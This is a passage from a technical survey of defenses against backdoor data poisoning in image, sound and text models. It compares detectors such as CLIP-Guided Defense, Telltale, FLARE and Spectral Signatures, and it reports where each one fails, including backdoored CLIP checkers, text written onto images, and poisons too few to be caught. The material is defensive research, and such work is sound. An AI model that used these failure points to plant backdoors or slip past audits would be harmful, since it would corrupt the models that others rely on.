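The other four attacks plant clean-label backdoors with 500 poisons each. One is Narcissus, and the other three are versions of Wicked Oddities, which chooses the target-class images that will make the attack most effective and adds a patch, a blended picture or a wave pattern to them. The table gives the ASR for SAGE and two other detectors. One of these, FLARE, combines features from every layer of a model trained on the suspect data.

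| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Confusion Training | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% | 10% | 5% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 27% | 81% | 7% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 46% | 57% | 10% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 34% | 76% | 7% |
| *Model's accuracy on clean images* | 95% | 93–95% | 91–95% | 46–55% |

FLARE stopped the attacks but discarded so much data that its models were of little use. SAGE has the best balance in the table, but it still leaves a serious backdoor, with a trigger that works on 46% of images. Han and colleagues don't report how many of these poisons SAGE found. Confusion Training did much better against Narcissus here than in the ASSET experiments, where the attack used a twentieth as many poisons.

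### Finding the first poison

The experiments supplied SAGE with verified poisons, but a real auditor has to find them. Li and colleagues write that finding even one can be "difficult, if not impossible" for an attack like Gradient Matching. Quick inspection would not be enough, because at a poison rate of 1%, people who performed like the inspectors in the Meta-Sift study would reject about 64 clean images for every poison that changes only the input. Han and colleagues envision slower forensic work, perhaps after an incident.

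Li and colleagues search for poisons by starting from one input that the finished model got wrong because of the attack. Their method estimates how strongly each training image influenced that prediction, then repeats the estimate after altering the input and giving it a random label. The poisons' influence collapses, while that of clean images shows no consistent change. With Gradient Matching on CIFAR-10, about 3% of the flagged images were poisons, so an expert would have to examine around 30 to find one, compared with 100 images picked at random. With BadNets, the expert would have to examine about six flagged images. Li and colleagues did not combine their method with SAGE, but an expert using SAGE could start with the images it flags. The method only helps once the attack has caused a visible error, which may be too late.

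The expert can also be wrong about the clean examples. In the invented vote above, suppose one of the two clean images from the target class is a poison, with the same 0.8 similarity to the suspect image. The suspect's score falls from 0.93 to 0.65. If both are poisons, it falls just below 0.5, and SAGE keeps the suspect image. Han and colleagues did not test such mistakes. They argue, reasonably, that an expert can check a few dozen images more reliably than hundreds, but each mistake also counts for more when there are so few votes.

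### Data unlike everyday photographs

Han and colleagues warn that SAGE may do worse on images such as medical scans. Evidence from outside poisoning research suggests this depends on the kind of scan. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) tested DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2 that learned only from natural images. Its features worked well for aligning MRI scans of the heart, but poorly for classifying pathology slides and for outlining structures in electron microscope images and PET scans. The paper's explanation is that the model learned shapes and structures, whereas PET scans show metabolic activity. An extractor that misses the differences between clean scans could easily miss a poison too, and local reference images would not fix that.

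Dey and Islam raise the same doubt about their own result. DINOv2's features classify CIFAR-10 images with 96.3% accuracy without any training on that dataset. Dey and Islam did not test medical or satellite images.

### AutoDetect

In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) tested a similar approach on images of military vehicles. They wanted to protect object detectors, which are models that find and classify each object in an image. The attack they studied, BadDet, pastes a visible patch into training images and changes the labels of the objects in them.

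AutoDetect uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder is trained on COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs, so it should rebuild ordinary scenes well and a strange patch badly. AutoDetect shrinks each image to 320 by 320 pixels, measures the average rebuilding error in every square of 25 by 25 pixels, and uses the highest average as the image's score.

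The threshold comes from local data. For the military images, the program measured the errors on 99 clean pictures and fitted a bell curve to them. It flags a picture if the error in its worst square is beyond a chosen point on that curve, such as the 95th percentile.

The test sets contained every picture twice, once clean and once with a patch. PAD is a patch detector that needs no clean data. PaDiM comes from industrial inspection, where it is used to find defects in near-identical products.

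| AUROC | COCO | VOC2007 (everyday photographs) | Military and civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.970 | 0.941 |
| PAD | 0.633 | 0.725 | 0.902 |
| PaDiM | 0.637 | 0.555 | 0.538 |

The autoencoder transferred well to the military pictures, and training it on local images instead did not improve the results. But the AUROC of 0.941 depends only on how the scores rank the pictures, not on the threshold, so it doesn't show that 99 clean images are enough to set a good threshold.

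Liezenga and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold only for VOC2007, where it was 95%. If the errors were evenly split, the TPR was 95% and the FPR 5%, as in the opening example, where one flag in six was right at a poison rate of 1%. Setting the threshold at the 95th percentile doesn't guarantee a 5% FPR. The researchers describe fitting a curve to all the squares, but each picture's score comes from its worst square out of nearly 88,000 overlapping ones, so a clean picture has many chances to exceed the threshold.

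AutoDetect also depends on the patch being large enough. With 25-pixel squares, its AUROC on COCO fell to 0.53 for patches 15 pixels wide and 0.50 for patches 10 pixels wide. Smaller squares raised the AUROC for 15-pixel patches to 0.83, but an auditor doesn't know the patch size in advance. Liezenga and colleagues expect AutoDetect to have little success against attacks that don't use patches, which include most of the attacks in SAGE's tests.

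The attack was weak on the vehicle data, succeeding at most 10% of the time when 20% of the training images were poisoned. At higher poisoning rates, the model also misclassified many images without a patch, so the wrong labels may have done more harm than the patch. The researchers did not remove the flagged images and retrain.

They concede that needing clean local images moves part of the problem to an earlier step, and suggest checking the 99 images by hand or selecting them with Meta-Sift. Checking by hand is more realistic here than for clean-label attacks, because people can easily see these patches. A single missed patch should also do little damage, because it would appear in fewer than one in 3,000 of the squares in the 99 images and barely change the curve.

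## A public pretrained model as a label checker: CLIP-Guided Defense

SAGE and AutoDetect need some local images that a person has checked. A label checker avoids this by using a public pretrained model to test whether each image fits its label. The usual choice is CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images to give an image and its caption similar feature vectors. CLIP can classify a new image without training on the auditor's classes, because a program can compare the image's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a stop sign" and pick the closest.

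Checking labels with CLIP can expose a stop sign labelled "speed limit", but not a clean-label poison. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces CLIP-Guided Defense (CGD), which combines CLIP with a second score from a model trained on the suspect data.

### Two scores for every image

For an image x with the given label y, the two scores are

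S_CLIP = −log p_CLIP(y | x) and S_model = −log p_model(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability that each model gives to the label. If CLIP gives the label a probability of 0.9, the first score is 0.1. If it gives 0.01, the score is 4.6, and the label probably doesn't fit.

The second score is the suspect model's loss after five passes through the data. Here a low loss suggests poisoning because CGD, like HARVEY, assumes that a model learns the trigger early.

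CGD then replaces each score with its percentile rank in the dataset, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Writing r_CLIP and r_model for the ranks, it puts an image in

- the clean part if r_CLIP ≤ 0.8 and r_model ≥ 0.2,
- the triggered part if r_CLIP > 0.9 or r_model < 0.1, and
- the mixed part otherwise.

Here is the rule applied to five road signs, with invented ranks.

| Image | Given label | r_CLIP | r_model | Part |
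|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop sign | Stop | 0.40 | 0.55 | Clean |
| Stop sign with a yellow square | Speed limit | 0.98 | 0.04 | Triggered |
| Speed-limit sign with a faint wave pattern | Speed limit | 0.35 | 0.03 | Triggered |
| Unaltered stop sign, relabelled by the attacker | Speed limit | 0.97 | 0.96 | Triggered |
| Blurred stop sign at night | Stop | 0.86 | 0.80 | Mixed |

Both scores catch the yellow square. Only the suspect model's score catches the wave pattern, and only CLIP's catches the relabelled sign, which has no added trigger for the model to learn quickly.

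### Removing the backdoor

CGD doesn't simply delete the triggered part. It continues training the suspect model, which already contains the backdoor, with three losses:

total loss = relearning + 0.025 × unlearning + 0.0005 × distillation.

Relearning is ordinary training on the clean part. Unlearning lowers the probability of the given label for each image in the triggered part, which weakens the link between trigger and target class. Distillation moves the model's predictions for those images towards CLIP's. For the stop sign with a yellow square, unlearning makes the model less likely to predict "speed limit", and distillation makes it more likely to predict "stop". None of these steps uses the mixed part.

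All three losses matter. Relearning alone left an average ASR of 86%. Adding unlearning reduced it to 54%, adding distillation instead reduced it to 13.5%, and using all three reduced it to 0.1%.

### Results for the final model

Xu and colleagues tested CLIP-Guided Defense (CGD) against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 5%. CGD reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 97.2% to 0.2% and raised average accuracy from 91.7% to 93.2%. The best of eight other defences left an average ASR of 20.3%. On CIFAR-100, GTSRB and a subset of ImageNet, CGD's average ASR was 1% or less, with little change in average accuracy.

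Splitting the data and retraining took 158 seconds on CIFAR-10. That excludes the 997 seconds needed to train the suspect model first, so an auditor starting from the raw data would need about 19 minutes.

The researchers also split the data using one score at a time. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each type of attack. In most of the dynamic attacks, the trigger varies from image to image. Clean-image attacks change only the labels.

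| Score used | Classic | Dynamic | Clean-label | Clean-image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 0.6% | 4.7% | 46.4% | 3.6% |
| Suspect model only | 1.0% | 57.7% | 1.3% | 38.7% |
| Both | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The clean-label results depend almost entirely on the suspect model learning the trigger early. The three clean-label attacks poisoned half of the target class, or 2,500 images, which gives the model plenty of chances to learn the trigger. At a poison rate of 1%, CGD still kept their ASR below 5%. Xu and colleagues did not test CGD against Narcissus, which needs far fewer poisons, and they acknowledge that their reasoning does not cover clean-label poisons that fail to produce a low loss.

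### How many of the flags are right

These results are for a purified model. Xu and colleagues give no TPR or FPR for the split itself, but the splitting rule limits what those rates can be. The triggered part combines the tenth of the images with the highest CLIP scores and the tenth with the lowest model scores. Whatever the poison rate, it holds between 10% and 20% of the dataset, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

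With 50,000 images, that is at least 5,000 flags. At a poison rate of 5%, no more than half of them can be right, and at 1% no more than a tenth. CGD would still flag at least 5,000 images if the dataset had no poison, so an auditor can't use the split to determine whether an attack took place. False flags do less damage in retraining, because the model learns from CLIP's predictions for the wrongly flagged images through distillation.

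CGD's clean part may sometimes contain poisoned images. The purification method I-BAU reduced the ASR of the clean-image attack GCB to 12.8% when it used images known to be clean, but the ASR was 86.4% when it used images from CGD's clean part. A few poisoned reference images caused a similar failure in the Meta-Sift experiments, so CGD's clean part probably included some GCB poisons. However, another purification method completely removed the same backdoor using CGD's images.

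*VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier label checker, does report how accurately it flags samples. A language model writes questions about each class, such as whether the object is designed for flying. A second model that accepts images answers them for each picture, and VDC flags the picture if fewer than half of the answers fit the label. On CIFAR-10, VDC had a TPR of 99.9% and an FPR of 2.75%. On ten dog breeds, which are harder to tell apart, the TPR was 98.7% and the FPR was 4.1%.

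VDC judges each image separately, so its error rates hardly depend on the poison rate. At a poison rate of 1%, about 27% of the images it flags on CIFAR-10 would be poisoned. At a poison rate of 9%, Zhu and colleagues removed the flagged images and retrained on the rest, and the attack success rate averaged 1.6%. They state that VDC is unsuitable for clean-label attacks.

### Images that CLIP does not know

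When CLIP replaces the clean reference set, the domain gap is between CLIP's training images and the suspect data. Xu and colleagues added random noise to CLIP's outputs on Tiny ImageNet, lowering its accuracy to 7.5%. They report that CGD still worked, leaving an attack success rate of 0.7%.

That test is easier than the 7.5% accuracy suggests, because random guessing among 200 classes would be right only 0.5% of the time. CGD also doesn't need CLIP's top prediction to be correct, as long as wrong labels get worse scores than right ones in most cases, and the noisy outputs still contain much of the information in the original ones. Random noise spreads the errors over all the images, whereas a CLIP model trained on too little data about a subject would make systematic errors and could give bad scores to nearly every clean image of one class.

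In a more realistic evaluation, the researchers tested CGD on 17 datasets with three attacks each. The ASR was below 10% in 49 of the 51 tests. CGD worked even on German traffic signs, only a third of which CLIP classified correctly. It clearly failed against one attack on SVHN, a collection of house numbers in ten classes, where CLIP's accuracy was 13.4%. That attack, BPP, subtly reduces the number of colours in an image, and its ASR remained at 100%. CGD stopped the other two attacks on SVHN, probably because the suspect model's score was enough to catch them.

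The test closest to a specialist domain used PCAM, a two-class set of microscope images of tissue. In that test, the choice of CLIP model mattered a lot against the BPP attack.

| Dataset | Version of CLIP | CLIP's accuracy | ASR after CGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Original | 13.4% | 100% |
| SVHN | Trained on LAION-400M | 27.7% | 15.2% |
| SVHN | Trained on LAION-2B | 38.8% | 2.6% |
| PCAM | Original | 52.3% | 69.5% |
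| PCAM | BiomedCLIP | 60.1% | 15.8% |
| PCAM | PubMedCLIP | 62.7% | 6.1% |

On PCAM, the original CLIP was hardly better than chance, and CGD left most of the backdoor in place. A medical version of CLIP let CGD remove most of it, even though its accuracy was only 63%. So the label checker doesn't have to be very accurate, but it needs some knowledge of the subject. These results cover only one attack, though, and many specialist fields have no CLIP model trained for them.

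An auditor can notice the problem without a clean set by comparing CLIP's answers with the suspect labels. At a poison rate of 5%, the accuracy measured this way is off by at most five percentage points. This would expose a useless checker, but it might not distinguish two medical checkers whose accuracies are as close as those in the table.

CGD could also use a stronger general model. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) lists public CLIP-type models with accuracies from 59.7% to 83.4%, and the version in CGD's main experiments is at 66.4%. A stronger model should reduce errors on everyday photographs, but it may not help much with tissue samples.

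Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, give more evidence of the difficulty with medical images. They mislabeled 10% of the images, choosing errors that a classifier would plausibly make, and measured F1, which combines the TPR and precision of the flags into one number. Flagging every image would give an F1 of 18%.

| Method | Skin lesions | Retinas | Prostate tissue |
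|---|---|---|---|
| DeFT (uses CLIP) | 15% | 18% | 41% |
| LEMoN (uses CLIP) | 31% | 34% | 56% |
| AUM (trains on the suspect data) | 43% | 41% | 61% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 48% | 47% | 73% |

On skin lesions, one of the CLIP-based checkers did worse than flagging every image. Li and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may generalise poorly to such images. Their method trains a CLIP-type model on the suspect data and tracks its predictions during training. The model comes to predict the given label confidently when an image is labelled correctly, but its predictions for mislabelled images continue to differ from their labels.

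This is a sensible way to find accidental labeling errors, but it may not work on backdoors. A trigger makes the wrong label easy to learn, so the model could soon predict it. Li and colleagues did not test the method on poisoned images.

### MISF: adapting the checker to the dataset

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MISF*, deal with the domain gap by training a new checker for each dataset. They have a language model write ten descriptions of each class, and an image generator, Stable Diffusion, make 50 pictures from each description. They then train a classifier on these 500 pictures per class and a small clean subset of real images.

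The classifier then selects suspect images that it considers clean. Its prediction must match the given label, and its uncertainty must be low. MISF measures uncertainty with the Gini impurity,

G = 1 − Σ pₖ²,

where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give G = 0.18, while 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.62. MISF accepts values below 0.5. It retrains on the selected images, selects more, and stops when over half of the images it accepted earlier have become more uncertain. Whatever remains counts as faulty.

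Like Meta-Sift, MISF relies on a model that has not learned the trigger, but MISF's starting point comes from outside the suspect data. Each round then brings the classifier closer to the real data.

Chen and colleagues tested the defense against four backdoor attacks on satellite photographs and on pictures of pet breeds. When 1% of the images were poisoned, it caught over 99% of them on average in both datasets, but it also wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean satellite photographs and 4.5% of the clean pet pictures. At those rates, only about a fifth of the flagged images would be poisoned.

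A comparison method flagged every image whose label differed from the prediction of BLIP, a general vision-language model. It wrongly flagged about half of the clean images in both datasets. A good general checker should do much better, since CLIP classified 87% of the same kind of pet pictures correctly in the CGD experiments. BLIP's high error rate may therefore not reflect a severe domain gap.

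The recommended version of MISF still needs a clean subset, but its designers also tested it without one, on data with wrong labels but no triggers. With 20% of the labels wrong, using only generated pictures gave a TPR of 96% to 99% and an FPR of 5% to 11%. Adding the clean subset reduced the FPR on satellite photographs from about 11% to 7% and hardly changed it on pet photographs. These results suggest that an auditor with no trusted images could use MISF, at least where an image generator can draw the subject. Chen and colleagues leave open the problem of attacks that keep the correct label.

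### When the checker itself has a backdoor

CLIP's training data came from the web, and an attacker may have poisoned it too. Xu and colleagues tested CGD with backdoored CLIP models. Even when CLIP and the suspect model shared a trigger and target class, the final ASR was 0.1%.

All of these tests used the BadNets patch, which the suspect model's score can expose by itself. They don't cover dynamic or clean-image attacks, where CGD depends on CLIP. If a backdoored CLIP's predictions matched the attacker's labels in one of those attacks, the suspect model's score would probably miss many of the poisons.

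*From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, a later method from the same team that checks a deployed model's predictions instead of the training data. PRISM rejects a prediction when CLIP gives it unusually little support. Without a second score, this check can fail if CLIP itself is backdoored. The ASR of a BadNets attack was 0.2% with a clean CLIP, but 100% with a CLIP that had the same trigger and target.

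An attacker can also mislead a clean CLIP by writing on the image. Adding the word "Plane" in red to images of other objects made CLIP classify 60% of them as aeroplanes. PRISM, which also compares each image with typical members of its predicted class, reduced this to 16%. The CGD experiments did not include this attack, but CGD's second score might still detect it, because a word that appears on every poisoned image would be easy for the suspect model to learn.

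It is harder to find a checker for specialist images that is both accurate and free of backdoors. Xu and colleagues tested PRISM on a model for microscope images of tissue, which had an accuracy of 98.7% and an ASR of 98.3%. Ordinary CLIP reduced the ASR to 3.5%, but its false alarms lowered accuracy to 87.9%. QuiltNet, a specialist version of CLIP, kept accuracy at 96.4%, but the researchers had given it the same backdoor, and the ASR stayed at 98.4%.

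They then used CLIP to check QuiltNet's predictions, and the corrected QuiltNet to check the model. This gave an accuracy of 95.8% and an ASR of 4.5%. It works only if the ordinary CLIP is clean and still classifies the images well enough to detect when a trigger has changed QuiltNet's prediction.

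## Detection from the suspect data alone: from Spectral Signatures to Telltale

An auditor with specialist images may have neither a clean reference set nor a public model that covers the subject. Some detectors need only the suspect data. They train a model on it and look for a trace that poisoned samples should leave, either in the model's internal features or in how quickly and steadily it learned each sample.

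### Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for the trace in the features of one late layer. The trigger strongly affects the model's prediction, so in a poisoned class the features should vary most along the direction that separates poisons from clean images. For each class, their method

1. subtracts the class's average feature vector from every image's vector,
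2. finds the direction v in which the results vary most (the top singular vector), and
3. gives image i the score τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)², where rᵢ is its feature vector and r̄ is the average.

Suppose the speed-limit class has ten images, two of which are stop signs with a yellow square. The model computes only two features, the first for darkness and the second for the square. The average feature vector across the ten images is (2, 2).

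| Images | Features | After subtracting the average | Squared distance from the average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 clean | (1, 0) | (−1, −2) | 5 | 4 |
| 1 clean, very bright | (0, 0) | (−2, −2) | 8 | 4 |
| 1 clean, taken at night | (10, 0) | (8, −2) | 68 | 4 |
| 2 poisoned | (2, 10) | (0, 8) | 64 | 64 |

After we subtract the average, the squared values of the first feature add up to 74 and those of the second to 160. The two features are uncorrelated here, so v is (0, 1). The night photograph lies slightly farther from the average than the poisons do, but it scores only 4.

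The method fails if the trigger leaves a weaker trace. If the poisons' second feature were 6 instead of 10, the squares of that feature would add up to only 58. The direction v would then point along the darkness feature, and the night photograph would score 64 while the poisons scored 0.

Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups separate if

‖μ_P − μ_C‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where μ_P and μ_C are the average features of the poisoned and clean images, σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. When a tenth of the class is poisoned, the averages have to be 7.7 standard deviations apart. At 1%, they have to be 24 apart. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, but rarer poisons do have to stand out more.

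*Spectral Signatures* tested its method by adding 250 or 500 poisons to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images. With a ResNet, the method left at most 7 poisons in the data when 500 were added, but up to 57 when 250 were added. The auditor must supply an upper limit on the number of poisons, and the method removes 1.5 times that many images from every class. With a limit of 500, it would remove 7,500 images from CIFAR-10, at least 7,000 of them clean. Researchers still use the method, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code.

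SPECTRE, which Hayase, Kong and colleagues published in 2021, addresses the problem of the night photograph. It estimates how clean features vary, then rescales the features so that the clean ones vary about equally in every direction. This step, called whitening, keeps darkness from hiding the trigger. The estimate has to be robust, meaning that a few outliers can't change it much. An ordinary estimate would include the variation that the poisons cause, so whitening would shrink the direction that exposes them. Gao and colleagues, whose own detector comes later in this section, list SPECTRE among the methods that need clean data, although robust estimates are designed for contaminated data.

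SPECTRE then scores each image with a formula from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019),

τᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ U (xᵢ − x̄),

where xᵢ is the whitened feature vector and x̄ the average. The matrix U gives more weight to directions in which the data still varies a lot. The score can therefore pick up poisons that are spread over several directions, which a single v could miss.

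Both methods depend on latent separability, and attacks designed to blend in have broken that assumption.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning

A detector can also use the loss instead of the features. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned a tenth of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks. For every attack, the loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. HARVEY and CLIP-Guided Defense later relied on the same pattern.

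Their method widens the gap in loss between clean and poisoned images. During the first 20 passes through the data, it pushes an image's loss back up whenever it drops below 0.5. This keeps the loss on clean images near 0.5, while the loss on poisoned images, which the model learns faster, still falls below it. The method then isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss. For the remaining 80 passes, it trains normally on the other images and raises the loss on the isolated ones, so the model unlearns the backdoor. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 97.7% to 7.7%.

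The method is limited as a detector because it isolates 1% of the data even when none is poisoned, and when a tenth is poisoned, that 1% can contain at most a tenth of the poisons. The pattern also has exceptions. Gao and colleagues found that the loss on Narcissus poisons stayed above the loss on clean images throughout training.

### Telltale

*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents Telltale, a detector designed for companies that collect data from many contributors and sell it to model developers. Such a company wants to clean its data once, without knowing what models its customers will train. Telltale uses each sample's loss throughout training, which can be recorded for any model trained by reducing a loss, whether the data is images, sound or text.

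Telltale assumes only that the losses of poisons behave differently from those of clean samples, not that they are higher or lower. It has four steps.

1. It trains a model in the ordinary way and records every sample's loss after each pass. Once the loss on held-out data levels off, training continues for a set number of passes, and Telltale keeps only the losses from this late period. In one CIFAR-10 test, it kept passes 93 to 120.
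2. An autoencoder built for sequences compresses each sample's series of losses, which removes some of the noise.
3. A Fourier transform rewrites the compressed series as a sum of waves. For each wave it gives an amplitude (its size) and a phase (where its peaks fall).
4. A clustering program, DBSCAN, groups samples that lie close together and marks isolated ones as outliers. Telltale treats what lies outside the main group as poisoned.

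For a series of T numbers ℓ₀, ℓ₁, …, the transform computes

F_k = Σ ℓ_t e^(−2πikt/T), with the sum over t from 0 to T − 1.

Suppose one sample's loss is 0.2 on each of four passes and another's alternates between 0.1 and 0.3. Both average 0.2. The first has amplitudes of 0.8, 0, 0 and 0, and the second has amplitudes of 0.8, 0, 0.4 and 0, where the 0.4 comes from the fluctuation.

DBSCAN works without a preset number of groups, which matters because most datasets are probably clean. When Gao and colleagues instead used k-means with the number of groups set to two, it flagged 51% of the images in a clean dataset.

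#### Results on images, sound and text

The table shows some of Telltale's results. The face dataset is unusual because the model predicts a number, the person's age. The attacker changed the age labels of the poisoned photographs to 50.

| Data | Trigger | Poison rate | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small patch (BadNets) | 1% | 99.9% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | Narcissus | 0.05% | 96.0% | 0.61% |
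| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Works on images of one class only | 1% | 98.7% | 0.75% |
| Spoken commands | A cough | 3% | 97.3% | 0.13% |
| Spoken digits | One second of noise | 1% | 94.7% | 0.27% |
| Film reviews | A misspelled word | 3% | 99.4% | 0.17% |
| Short questions | "Do" at the start | 1% | 95.4% | 0.38% |
| Faces | White square | 1% | 100% | 0.04% |

These are very good results for a method that uses no clean data. In the BadNets test, about 86% of the flagged images were poisoned. The Narcissus attack used only 25 poisoned images, so even an FPR of 0.61% meant about 300 false flags for 24 correct ones. Gao and colleagues state in their abstract that the TPR was always at least 95.52% and the FPR at most 0.61%, but the table contains exceptions to both bounds.

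Some of the poisons that Telltale misses may be harmless. It missed 67 of 2,500 WaNet poisons, and the trained model did not assign 40 of those 67 to the attacker's class.

On an unpoisoned copy of CIFAR-10, Telltale's FPR was 1.24%, compared with 6.6% for Confusion Training and 37% for ASSET, both of which had clean data. Telltale still flagged 620 images, slightly more than the 580 or so it flagged in the BadNets test, so here too you can't tell from the number of flags whether the data is poisoned.

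Telltale also did well against a backdoor that works only on aeroplanes. To plant it, the attacker also adds the trigger to images of other classes but leaves their labels correct. Telltale found 97.6% of these poisons and flagged 0.45% of the clean images. Confusion Training found almost as many poisons, while ASSET found 73% and flagged 38% of the clean images.

#### Why the transform helps

In a CIFAR-10 test, removing the Fourier transform lowered the TPR to 83% and raised the FPR to 40%. Gao and colleagues explain that signals that overlap in time are often easier to separate by frequency.

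This can't be the whole explanation, because a Fourier transform preserves the relative distances between series, and DBSCAN depends only on distances. Describing the result by amplitude and phase does change the relative distances, so that step could account for some of the benefit. Scale could also account for some, because the version of the transform that Gao and colleagues used enlarges all distances, while they report a single neighbourhood radius of 5 for DBSCAN. It is also unclear what a frequency means here, since the numbers in the autoencoder's compressed output need not follow the order of the training passes.

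Telltale works better with only the losses from late in training. With these, it found 96% of the Narcissus poisons at an FPR of 0.61%, compared with 84% at an FPR of 4.3% when it used the losses from all of training. Early in training, the losses of all samples change a great deal, which hides smaller differences between poisoned and clean samples.

Gao and colleagues also tested Telltale against an attack designed to defeat latent separability by hiding poisons in a model's features. With 150 poisons in CIFAR-10, Telltale found 95% of them and wrongly flagged about 980 clean images. An attacker who knew about Telltale could instead try to give poisons the loss curves of clean images, but Gao and colleagues did not test this.

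### FLARE

Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) argue in *FLARE* that many detectors rely on a hidden assumption that the backdoor is easier to learn than the real classes. This is usually true when every trigger leads to one target class. It is less likely in an all-to-all attack, where each triggered image gets the label of the class after its own. In an untargeted attack, poisoned samples get random labels, which are even harder to learn.

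Hou and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 with all three kinds of attack. Over the first ten passes, the ASR of the ordinary attacks rose quickly towards 100%. For the other two kinds, it stayed below the model's accuracy on clean images, and for untargeted attacks it was close to zero. The layer in which poisons separated from clean images also varied. With an all-to-all BadNets attack, the poisons formed a distinct group in middle layers but not in the deeper layers, which most detectors use.

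FLARE therefore collects evidence from every layer. A convolutional layer produces many feature maps, which are grids of numbers that each show where in the image a certain pattern occurs. For each number a in a map, FLARE calculates how common such a value is,

â = (1/√(2πσ²)) exp(−(a − μ)²/(2σ²)),

where μ and σ² are the map's average and variance, which the network stores during training. (Hou and colleagues print the formula without the square on a − μ, apparently by mistake, since they want unusually small values to count as well as large ones.) FLARE keeps only the lowest â in each map. With an average of 0 and a variance of 1, a value of 0.5 gives 0.35 and a value of 4 gives 0.0001, so a single extreme value anywhere in the map determines the result.

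The program compresses these numbers and groups the images by how densely they are packed. As it demands a higher density, loose groups break up and tight ones survive. A group's stability is

κ = λ_end − λ_start,

where λ_start is the density at which the group first appears and λ_end is the density at which it splits. Poisons share a trigger, so they should form a tight, stable group. FLARE divides the dataset into two groups and flags the more stable one.

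Clean images can also form tight groups, one for each class, especially in the last layers, which separate the classes. FLARE drops layers from the end, one at a time, until the larger group no longer splits. In one comparison, the false positive rate was 20% without this step and zero with it.

#### Tests of FLARE

Hou and colleagues tested FLARE against 22 attacks on CIFAR-10, nearly all at a poison rate of 10%. FLARE detected more than 95% of the poisoned samples in 21 of the attacks and 80.5% in the other, an untargeted version of WaNet. It never flagged more than 0.3% of the clean samples. None of the five other detectors found more than 35% of the poisoned samples in any all-to-all or untargeted attack.

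Confusion Training found only 4% of the poisons in the all-to-all BadNets attack, although Qi and colleagues had reported 87% for an attack of this kind. The high poison rate may partly explain the difference, as Pan and colleagues suspected in their own tests.

On unpoisoned data, FLARE flagged 0.01% of CIFAR-10 and 2.9% of Tiny ImageNet. It added three minutes to 23 minutes of training. Against an attack designed to blend in, at a poison rate of 10%, it caught 92% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones.

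FLARE uses a stability threshold to decide when to stop dropping layers, and the wrong value can make it flag many clean images. With thresholds between 0.01 and 0.03, the false positive rate was close to zero in all five attacks tested. At 0.04, FLARE flagged 34% of the clean images in a clean-label attack, and at 0.05 it also flagged 41% in the all-to-all BadNets attack. An auditor who doesn't know which images are clean has no direct way to check the setting.

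This may help explain why FLARE discarded so much data in the SAGE experiments. The attacks there poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, while Hou and colleagues tested no poisoning rate below 2%. FLARE always flags one of its two groups. If the poisons are too few or too varied to form the tightest group, it can flag a large group of clean images instead.

### Can a detector tell a backdoor from a natural feature?

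Each of these methods assumes something about how poisons behave, and each assumption has exceptions. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that detection requires some assumption about the clean data or the attack, because without one a trigger is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data.

Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE use ideas from robust statistics, where the task is to find corrupted points in data from a known kind of distribution. If uncorrupted measurements follow a bell curve, a value ten standard deviations from the average is suspicious. Nobody has a comparable description of all natural photographs, so it is much less clear what should count as an outlier.

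Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels correct. A model trained on the resulting dataset became more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. The hat works as a trigger, but a dataset could contain cats in hats without any attacker. If an attacker's dataset and an honest photographer's were identical, a detector that used only the data would have to classify both the same way, and it would be wrong about one of them.

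A model can have such a weakness even when nobody has tampered with its data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that models trained on clean data have natural counterparts to most kinds of planted backdoor.

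These examples are persuasive, but they don't formally prove that detection is impossible, and it can still work in many cases. Many real triggers look nothing like a natural feature, and an auditor may know, for example, that road signs rarely have yellow squares. Trusted photographs of cats without hats would give an auditor reason to suspect the hats, but an auditor without such photographs has to rely on an assumption.

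Khaddaj and colleagues also point out how other common assumptions fail. Some defences assume that the trigger is small, but it can be a large object such as a hat. Others assume that training on poisons does not help the model classify clean images, but a clean-label attack can violate this assumption because its poisoned images are still correctly labelled. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) instead proposes removing backdoors without detecting them first.

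#### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

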